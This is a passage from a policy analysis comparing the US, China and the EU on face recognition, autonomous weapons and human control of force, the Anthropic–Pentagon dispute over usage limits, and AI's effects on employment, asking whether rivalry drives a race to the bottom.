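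China's rules on face recognition took effect in June 2025. Companies must have a specific need for the technology, and generally must get consent and offer another way to prove identity. An organisation that stores face data on 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities. The rules ban face recognition equipment in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms, but allow it in public places where public security requires it. They exempt research and the training of algorithms, so they do little to limit the use of face data to train AI.

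These rules do little to limit the state. In Xinjiang, as Risse describes, the authorities have combined face-recognition cameras with DNA samples, voice recordings and compulsory phone software to monitor a Muslim minority of about 12 million people. The system produces risk scores that can lead to detention.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Live identification by police** | Banned, with exceptions for serious cases | No general federal ban; some local limits | Allowed for public security |
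| **Use by companies** | Strict data protection rules; no indiscriminate collection of faces | Depends on the state | Need, consent and an alternative generally required |
| **Largest gap** | National security, migration and recorded footage | Federal immigration enforcement | Use by the state; training of algorithms |

### Whether democracies are copying China

These developments are a poor fit for the definition of a race to the bottom. The EU and China both tightened some rules in 2025. American federal practice became more intrusive, and the lack of a federal law could count as keeping a standard low. The data study gives some support to Mark Zuckerberg's warning to the Senate about limits on face recognition, but none of the three studies shows that such warnings stopped Congress from passing a law.

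Domestic aims explain most of the surveillance better than foreign rivalry does. Chinese police bought more surveillance technology after local unrest, and ICE buys systems to find and deport people. In the EU, Hungary's parliament passed a law in March 2025 that banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended.

Rivalry may still play a part in China's case. The central government wants to lead the world in AI and subsidises AI companies, so it may welcome the commercial benefits of contracts that local police sign for their own reasons. The contract data can't separate the government's motive from that of the police.

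There is also little evidence that China's rivals have lowered their own standards in response to its sales. Of the 23 American companies in the export study, three became more selective about their customers by limiting sales: IBM according to a country's type of regime, Microsoft for police departments, and Google for all governments. The other 20 had published no such limits. China's export bias towards autocracies predates 2018, when the first of these limits appeared, so American restraint does not explain it.

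Most reasons for domestic surveillance would therefore remain even if the United States and China agreed to stop competing. Exports are different because the people watched by an imported system have no say in the exporting country's laws. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, a version of the export study published by Brookings, proposes that governments regulate this trade as they do other products that harm people beyond the buyer and seller. Since most deals involve neither China nor the United States, such rules would also need to cover European and other suppliers.

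## Military use and human control of force

Competition between countries should be most likely to lower standards in military use, because armed forces prepare to fight foreign rivals, while police buy surveillance technology mostly because of events at home. In 2026 the US government ordered a revision of its rules on autonomous weapons so that the weapons could be deployed faster. It also tried to exclude an AI company from defence work for refusing to drop two limits on the use of its models. Much less is public about China's armed forces, so it is hard to tell whether the two countries are responding to each other.

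### The security dilemma

A state that strengthens its defences can alarm a rival, which cannot be sure the step is defensive. The rival responds, and both end up less safe. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma.

Suppose governments A and B both have armed drones that can attack each other's. A's drones take 30 seconds from spotting a target to firing, including 25 seconds for a human operator to check the images and approve the shot. B then introduces drones that fire within five seconds, without approval. B's drones now shoot first, so A's commanders see the operator as a weakness. They cut approval to three seconds, which leaves time to press a button but not to check the images. B's advantage has shrunk from 25 seconds to three, so B looks for ways to fire even faster. B may only have wanted to protect its bases, but A can't observe B's intentions.

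If shooting first decides the battle, each government gains by removing its drone operators whatever the other does, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. If drones without operators often hit civilians or their own side, each government might keep its operators as long as it trusted the other to do the same. That trust is hard to establish because governments can count missiles by satellite but can't see whether a person approves a drone's shots.

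The war in Ukraine is already an example, according to Arbel and Tokson, because both sides use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Speed is only one reason for this. Both armies also jam radio signals, and a drone that needs permission to strike can't receive it after losing contact with its operator. Jamming would give armies a reason to use autonomous drones even if no enemy weapon made decisions in seconds.

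### Where the pressure acts

Shorter testing gives weaker evidence that a weapon works. If an army wants to be 95% confident that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 100 attempts, it needs about 300 trials without a mistake, because a weapon with a 1% error rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. An army that cuts its trials by 90% must therefore either raise the error rate it allows tenfold or use the weapon without knowing whether it meets the original limit.

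AI models also need testing more often than most equipment. Developers cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains. The military tests each new model before use. Yet the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set a goal in its January AI strategy of deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. The strategy also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, except those set by law, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

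A person can still approve every target but review each one less carefully, as in the three-second check. An operator who must approve hundreds of targets a day may accept whatever the system recommends.

The greatest danger is probably the speed of escalation. If two automated systems each respond five seconds after the other, they can make 12 moves in a minute, before either country's leader has heard about the first. Rendall and colleagues worry that governments with less time to decide in a crisis might delegate even the launch of nuclear weapons to AI. Several nuclear powers have promised not to do this, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and automation might appeal to a state that is falling behind.

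Rendall and colleagues concede that AI could make more rational decisions than people in a crisis, but it could also miss things that people grasp intuitively. They cite Kenneth Payne's argument that an AI programmed to treat opponents as purely rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. States might also fear that a rival could use AI to find and destroy their submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving them unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this, but even an unfounded fear could make a government quicker to attack.

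### Rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

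Senior officials must approve the weapons this policy covers before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to tell congressional committees about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

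In contrast, President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Gallego's office. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. The memorandum shows what the White House wanted, but not how far the Pentagon would go in revising the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the memorandum also tells agencies to accelerate "responsibly".

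China has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but not on their development. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it described unacceptable weapons as having five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to do more than people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, one that can be stopped after it starts would be allowed.

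China is building many uncrewed weapons. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI and can carry out combat-support tasks on its own. At a parade in Beijing that September, the army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, ground vehicles and large submarines. Parades and trade shows do not reveal how much these systems would do without human approval in a war, and China has published no detailed policy comparable to the American directive.

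Legislators left military AI out of the EU's AI Act because they regarded national security as member states' responsibility and international law as a better framework for regulating lethal force. The Commission's first draft in 2021 already excluded military AI, so the exclusion was not a concession to the recent AI race. The EU does set one limit through its budget, by barring the European Defence Fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. Member states can still develop such weapons with their own money.

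EU governments spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024, 19% more than in 2023. In March 2025 the Commission proposed a plan to mobilise up to €800 billion more, including €150 billion in loans that governments can use to buy military AI, among other things. Most of this increase is a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection, and little of it is a response to competition with China over AI.

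| | Position on autonomous weapons | Recent change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Human judgement over the use of force, but not approval of every shot | Order to revise the policy and speed up deployment | How much judgement is "appropriate" |
| **China** | Ban on the use of a narrowly defined group | More uncrewed weapons | Probably any weapon that people can switch off |
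| **EU** | Left to member states, with a limit on EU funding | Much higher defence spending | Weapons that member states pay for themselves |

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause for all the department's contracts for AI services.

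The two sides' stated intentions were similar. The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the department to make it more reliable, but the department had not accepted. The two sides disagreed largely about who should decide when AI was ready for use in such weapons.

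Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the California court, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater".

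Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

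On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the separate designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority considered future models as well as those already delivered, because Anthropic could train a new version to refuse tasks the Pentagon needs. The company's good intentions made no legal difference. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

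The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

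The dispute shows a government trying to remove a standard that was stricter than the law, but it is weaker evidence that a foreign rival was the reason. Hegseth's January strategy described military AI as a race, but neither his announcement nor Trump's mentioned China. Both complained that a company was trying to dictate to the armed forces. The competitors who weakened Anthropic's bargaining position were American. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court noted in April that the country was in an active military conflict. A war gives commanders separate reasons to resist limits.

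### Google's pledge against weapons work

Google had openly mentioned foreign competition a year earlier. In 2018, employees protested against its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons from its AI principles. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law.

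Google also had commercial reasons to drop the pledge. Amazon and Microsoft were already major suppliers to the American military, and OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024. Google's explanation shows that it considered foreign rivalry an acceptable public reason for the change, but it does not show that Google would have kept the pledge without a Chinese competitor.

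### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

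The report relies on Bessent's description and cites no written text. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The first part of Bessent's wording covers all military decisions, but the second covers only major actions, and he did not define "major" or "involved". A general who approved an operation and then let drones choose 500 targets could claim to have been involved. Bessent mentioned no inspections or other way to check compliance.

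Even so, the understanding goes further than the position that Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, both governments would prefer to keep some human control, and the definition of a race to the bottom requires such a shared preference. The security dilemma suggests that competition does affect the commitment, although Bessent insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition". A government that fears losing a battle has a reason to interpret "involved" loosely.

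### Why armies want reliable weapons

Armed forces also have reasons to resist lower standards, since unreliable weapons can kill friendly forces. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, largely automatic American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which did not require an agreement with a rival. Former heads of the American armed services and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

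China's leaders also have a political reason to keep weapons under human control. The Communist Party insists on strict control over the army, which is hard to reconcile with weapons that act without orders.

These motives give armies more reason to make weapons reliable than to keep them under human control. An army has less reason to keep an operator once a weapon works well without one. Commanders also have a stronger interest in protecting their own troops than in protecting foreign civilians. Reliable weapons can still cause a disaster, because two opposing automated systems could each respond as designed and escalate a minor clash into a war.

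### Whether the rivals respond in kind

The United States has clearly moved towards lower standards, although Congress has tightened the reporting requirements for waivers. An order to revise a policy also does not show that soldiers now exercise less judgement.

Foreign rivalry is better documented as a cause in military policy than in most civilian rules. Hegseth justified the push for speed by citing a race. Preparing for foreign opponents is also his department's job, so its officials have less need than a technology company to invent a rival. They may have wanted some of the cuts even without foreign rivalry.

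The evidence is weakest on China's response. Its plans for "intelligentised" warfare began years before Hegseth's orders, and no public evidence shows that it has cut testing or human approval because of them. Military secrecy could hide either such cuts or restraint, and American planners have little reason to count on restraint they cannot see.

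## Replacing workers or assisting them

Unlike armed forces, many employers compete mainly with rivals in their own country. They can use AI to do a task in place of a worker (automation) or to make a worker more productive or able to do new tasks (labour augmentation). In the United States, employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers, mostly because companies are hiring fewer of them. Little evidence connects this to competition with China, where labour arbitrators have limited companies' freedom to dismiss people whose jobs AI has taken over.

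### How tasks move between workers and machines

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, some for workers and some for machines. In a simple version of their 2018 model, the tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, workers do the rest, and every task earns the same share of income. This gives

workers' share of income = N − I

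Automation raises I, which lowers workers' share. New tasks raise N. People do the new tasks at first, while the oldest tasks, which machines were doing, disappear.

Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.4, so workers receive 60% of income. If machines take over another tenth of the tasks, I rises to 0.5 and workers' share falls to 50%. If inventions then create the same number of new tasks, N rises to 1.1 and the share returns to 60%.

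Workers can earn more even when their share of income falls, because automation also raises total income. If total income is 100 and workers receive 60, a fall in their share to 50% leaves them with more than before only if total income rises above 120. If automation raises total income by only 5%, they receive 52.5.

The effect of automation therefore depends largely on how much better the machine is than the worker. Suppose a company has ten workers, each of whom costs 100 a year and produces goods worth 120. If AI can do one worker's job for 98, the company saves 2, or 0.2% of its wage bill. It produces no more than before, and one person loses a job. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

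Suppose the company instead buys a tool that makes each worker 30% more productive. Each then produces goods worth 156. If the tool costs 10 per worker, the company gains 26 per worker and has no reason to dismiss anyone, as long as it can sell the extra goods. If it can't, eight workers with the tool can produce everything it sells, and augmentation eliminates two jobs.

### Proposals to steer AI towards helping workers

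In a well-known essay, *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI developers aim too much at replacing workers. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if people could not tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson argues that machines built to match people become substitutes for them, so workers lose bargaining power. A government could tax the machines' owners and share out the money. The trap is that people whom the economy no longer needed would have little power to stop the owners from ending the payments.

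Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation produces less wealth. If engineers had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no modern medicine. Most of the gains in living standards since then have come from new products, which also created new kinds of work.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, use the task model to sort technologies by their effect on workers:

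| What the technology does | Example | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Makes workers faster at existing tasks** | An electric cable stripper | Mixed, because higher output can lower prices |
| **Improves an existing machine** | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Mixed, for the same reason |
| **Automates tasks** | A robot that installs cables | Existing skills lose value |
| **Lets less expert workers do expert tasks** | A clip-on blood oxygen meter | Newcomers gain, but experts may lose |
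| **Creates new tasks** | Fibre-optic networks | New skills become valuable |

They count only the last kind as clearly good for workers. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But since 1980 most new work has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs, so it has done little for the factory and office workers whom machines displaced.

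Some examples of helpful AI are modest. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform added a tool that converts between text and speech so that couriers with impaired hearing could phone customers. Those couriers had been getting worse reviews than others, and the tool closed the gap. The electrical company Schneider Electric has an AI assistant that reportedly halves the time engineers need to write maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages.

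Acemoglu and colleagues also explain why companies might automate too much, even when the economy as a whole doesn't gain. Suppose the worker in the earlier example, who costs 100, would earn 80 in their next-best job because their current company has been sharing some of its profits with staff. The company saves 2 by replacing the worker with AI that costs 98, but the economy loses 18 because the worker's labour is worth only 80 elsewhere. Managers may also automate to weaken a union.

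Their nine proposals rely heavily on government purchasing. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health care, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools, so officials could buy AI designed to help nurses and teachers without regulating anyone else. Other proposals include taxing labour and machines more equally, funding research on how people and AI work together, and giving workers more say.

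Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that such steering helps most where safety nets work badly, because a government that can easily compensate people has less need to protect their jobs. In their model, the benefits of steering grow at first as technology reduces the value of labour, but later shrink, and the government then does better to redistribute income. At that stage, innovation policy should aim less at making workers productive and more at improving people's lives directly.

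### Whether anyone can pick the right tools

The economist Joshua Gans is unconvinced. A skill pays well partly because few people have it, so a tool that gives more people the skill can lower that pay. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans points out that by this standard, teaching everyone to read was bad for the few who already could. It is also impossible to predict reliably how a tool will affect jobs. An AI teaching aid might lead schools to hire more teachers, or let people with less training do the job. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, adds that millions of business decisions shape a technology's effect on jobs.

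History supports the view that a technology's effect on employment is hard to predict from its design. Brynjolfsson gives the example of the jet engine, which let each pilot carry far more passengers. Airlines could have employed fewer pilots, but cheaper flights attracted so many customers that airlines employed more.

This objection is strong against subsidising particular tools but much weaker against equalising taxes, which would not require officials to know which tools augment workers. Brynjolfsson concedes that the two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart in practice, so he prefers broad measures such as tax changes and training to technology mandates.

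Gans also says Acemoglu and colleagues fail to tie their proposals to a specific market failure. The worker whose next job pays 80 is an example of such a failure, but it is unclear how often companies adopt AI for that reason. Acemoglu and colleagues admit their view of where AI investment is going relies on anecdotes and an "informal assessment".

Augmentation also may not last. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a machine can be a useful assistant despite making mistakes, but must be almost flawless to replace an expert. In February 2026, they doubted that AI would soon be able to do nearly all human work. Their argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable, and if they are wrong about the timing, the shift to redistribution that Korinek and Stiglitz describe could come soon.

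### Automation as a trap for companies

Competition between companies could also push them to automate more than they would like. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model an industry of N identical companies. Each time a company replaces a worker with AI, it saves s. The displaced worker then spends less on the industry's products, which reduces the industry's total sales by ℓ. The companies share the market equally, so the one that replaced the worker loses only ℓ/N. Each further task is harder to automate, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises.

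A company keeps automating until the next task would cost it more than it saved. The share of tasks it automates is

(s − ℓ/N)/k

If the companies could agree on the share that gave them the highest total profit, they would choose

(s − ℓ)/k

Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI costs 30, so s is 70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each replacement costs the industry 35 in sales. With k at 100, the results are:

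| Number of companies | Share of tasks each automates | Share that gives the highest total profit |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 35% | 35% |
| **2** | 52.5% | 35% |
| **10** | 66.5% | 35% |
| **Very many** | 70% | 35% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between governments A and B. Each company gains by automating beyond 35% whatever the others do, but when they all do so, they all end up with lower profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that retraining and employee shareholding reduce the problem, but that only a tax on automation would remove it.

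The illustration probably overstates the trap for a single industry, because no industry receives half of what its own workers spend. If the figure were 5%, each replacement would cost the industry only 3.5, and companies acting together would still want to automate 66.5% of tasks. The rest of the economy would bear the larger loss. The trap disappears if displaced workers quickly find jobs that pay as much.

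The model doesn't distinguish between foreign and domestic companies, so a competitor of either kind adds equally to the number of companies. Going from ten companies to very many raises automation by only 3.5 percentage points. An industry with plenty of domestic companies would therefore automate too much even without foreign competitors.

Companies may invest too little in beginners for a similar reason. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that junior staff learn by doing routine work, the work AI automates most easily. A company that stops hiring them saves money now, but the profession later has fewer experts who can check what AI produces. Since experienced workers can change employers, a company that trains beginners may lose them to a competitor.

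### Where foreign rivals could add pressure

In their research review *Artificial Intelligence and work*, Deranty and Corbin (2022) name the pursuit of profit and national rivalry as the main pressures on how AI enters the workplace, but they do not estimate how much each matters. National rivalry could add to several incentives that already favour automation.

OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition makes replacing workers the measure of success. The ambition to match humans goes back at least to Turing, so competition with China did not create it. But the 2024 proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI made that ambition a national security aim.

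Taxes can also make it profitable to replace a worker when it otherwise wouldn't be. Brynjolfsson notes that in 2021 the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Employers also pay payroll tax on wages. Suppose the worker who costs 100 receives 93 in wages and the other 7 is payroll tax. The company saves 2 by paying 98 for AI instead, but without the payroll tax it would save 5 by keeping the worker.

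Congress increased this advantage for machines in July 2025 by permanently letting companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the first year. Foreign competition may help keep taxes on capital low, because investors can move money abroad more easily than workers can move. But that competition is much older than the AI race and involves low-tax countries such as Ireland as much as China.

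Rivalry has a clearer role in government efforts to adopt AI quickly, such as China's AI+ targets and the White House's push to automate the Defense Department's workflows. The Chinese targets measure how much people use AI, not whether it assists them. Brynjolfsson argues that giving an existing task to a machine is usually simpler than redesigning the work so that people and machines do it together. Officials and managers with deadlines therefore have a reason to replace workers. No study has measured how often this happens.

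### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the monthly records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used these records to compare workers in occupations with high and low exposure to AI, allowing for events that affect a whole company, such as a fall in sales. In the paper's November 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 16% in the high-exposure occupations relative to the low-exposure ones.

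The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found that the gap had widened to 19% by June 2026. For every 100 young workers there would have been in exposed occupations if employment had kept pace with less exposed occupations, there were 81. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies were mainly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay had changed little.

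The study also found that employment of young people fell mostly in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it mainly to support their own work. The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology companies and allowed for interest rates and remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. It is also larger in their sample than in national surveys. They found no sign of widespread job losses.

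Data on how people use AI give a mixed picture of the balance between automation and augmentation. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of the use of its models through business software was automation. In its chat app, automation made up 49% of conversations and augmentation 47%. By Anthropic's January 2026 report, augmentation was ahead again in the app, at 52% to 45%. These figures count uses, not jobs, so a programmer who hands Claude a bug to fix adds to the automation figure even if no one loses work.

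Survey evidence looks less alarming than the payroll data. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump from earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

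Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead is not working in an exposed occupation but is not unemployed either. That would still be a loss for the graduate, but a smaller one than unemployment.

The findings on wages conflict more sharply. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment company Apollo, combined Anthropic's usage data with pay and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations that used AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. The payroll study found that employment changed but pay changed little. The results may differ because Edlich and Slok looked at workers of all ages, which would make a fall in hiring of the youngest hard to see.

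### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour research organisation, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. The estimate compares actual white-collar employment of about 31.9 million with the 33.4 million expected if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

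The estimate depends heavily on which years set the trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Levanon, uses 2015 to 2019, when these sectors grew steadily by 1.9% a year, and finds a shortfall of about 3 million jobs. The longer period includes the 2008 financial crisis, which makes the expected growth slower and the shortfall smaller.

Neither number shows how many jobs AI replaced. The report mentions higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic as other possible causes. The timing also makes it less likely that AI is the whole explanation. White-collar employment peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), and OpenAI released ChatGPT only on the last day of that month.

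AI could still have deepened the decline later. Axios reports that these sectors kept increasing their output while employing 1.9% fewer people than at the peak, so output per worker rose. The report's data on job advertisements also resemble the payroll findings. In industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy barely changed.

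### Europe and China

There is much less evidence of this kind for the EU and China. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. AI chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The study covers one small country and ended before AI agents became common, so it provides little evidence about the EU in 2026.

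China's youth unemployment rate is poor evidence about AI's effect on jobs. The official rate for non-students aged 16 to 24 reached 18.9% in August 2025, but a record number of graduates had just entered a labour market weakened by a long property slump. China leads in replacing factory labour with robots. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Its shrinking working-age population and huge manufacturing sector would give it reasons to buy robots even without an American rival.

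### What employers owe workers

The EU has the most detailed workplace rules on AI, but they mostly cover systems that manage workers, not ones that replace them. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned employers from using AI to read workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act treats systems for hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring as high-risk. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using one, but the EU has postponed this and other duties to December 2027.

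A separate directive on platform work bars platforms from letting an algorithm close the account of a worker, such as a delivery courier, without a human decision. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Such protections matter because AI can harm workers without replacing them. Acemoglu and colleagues consider intrusive workplace surveillance far worse than automation. They describe a call-centre company in Colombia that used AI to monitor employees in their homes and send managers screenshots of people eating at their desks.

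Under a 1998 directive on collective redundancies, a European company that wants to replace many employees with AI must first consult their representatives, but it can still go ahead afterwards.

Chinese law gives some workers stronger protection. An employer may end a contract if a "major change" in circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data until his company switched to AI and dismissed him, citing such a change. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal illegal because adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an outside event. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in a case publicised in April 2026. Such cases guide other tribunals but do not bind them.

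China's AI+ programme also calls for assessing AI's risks to employment and directing innovation resources towards uses that create jobs. This is close to the steering that Korinek and Stiglitz propose, but the programme does not explain how officials would identify those uses.

Most American employers can dismiss workers for almost any reason, including to replace them with AI. Employers with at least 100 employees must usually give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. The federal government's AI plan focuses on training workers and collecting data. Work Shift's *fomo on economic mobility* mentions a White House effort to track how AI changes job tasks. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI.

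| | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replacing employees with AI** | Allowed, with notice of mass layoffs | Not a sufficient ground for dismissal in publicised cases | Allowed after consultation on collective redundancies |
| **AI that manages workers** | Few federal rules; some state laws | Platforms must protect pay and rest when algorithms assign work | Some uses banned; duties to inform workers from 2027 |
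| **Stated aim for jobs** | AI that complements workers | AI that creates jobs | Protection through information and consultation |

All these rules on replacement protect people who already have jobs. But the gap in the American payroll data comes mainly from young people whom companies never hired, and notice periods and consultation rights don't help them. Strict limits on dismissal could make the problem worse, because a company that expects AI to take over a job soon may hesitate to give anyone a permanent contract.

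### Whether foreign rivalry tips the choice

The definition of a race to the bottom is hard to apply to work because none of the three powers has set a standard for how much AI should assist workers. The clearest decline is in the hiring of young Americans, but it is doubtful that foreign rivalry caused it. The studies do not compare companies that face Chinese competitors with companies that don't. The decline also remains when technology companies, which are the most directly involved in the AI race, are excluded. An American insurer that hires fewer junior analysts is probably trying to keep up with other American insurers.

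China has not responded by weakening workers' legal protection either. Its publicised cases made it more expensive for companies to replace workers during the supposed race. The two governments' policies on AI adoption are more similar, since both push for speed, but China's also promises more attention to job losses.

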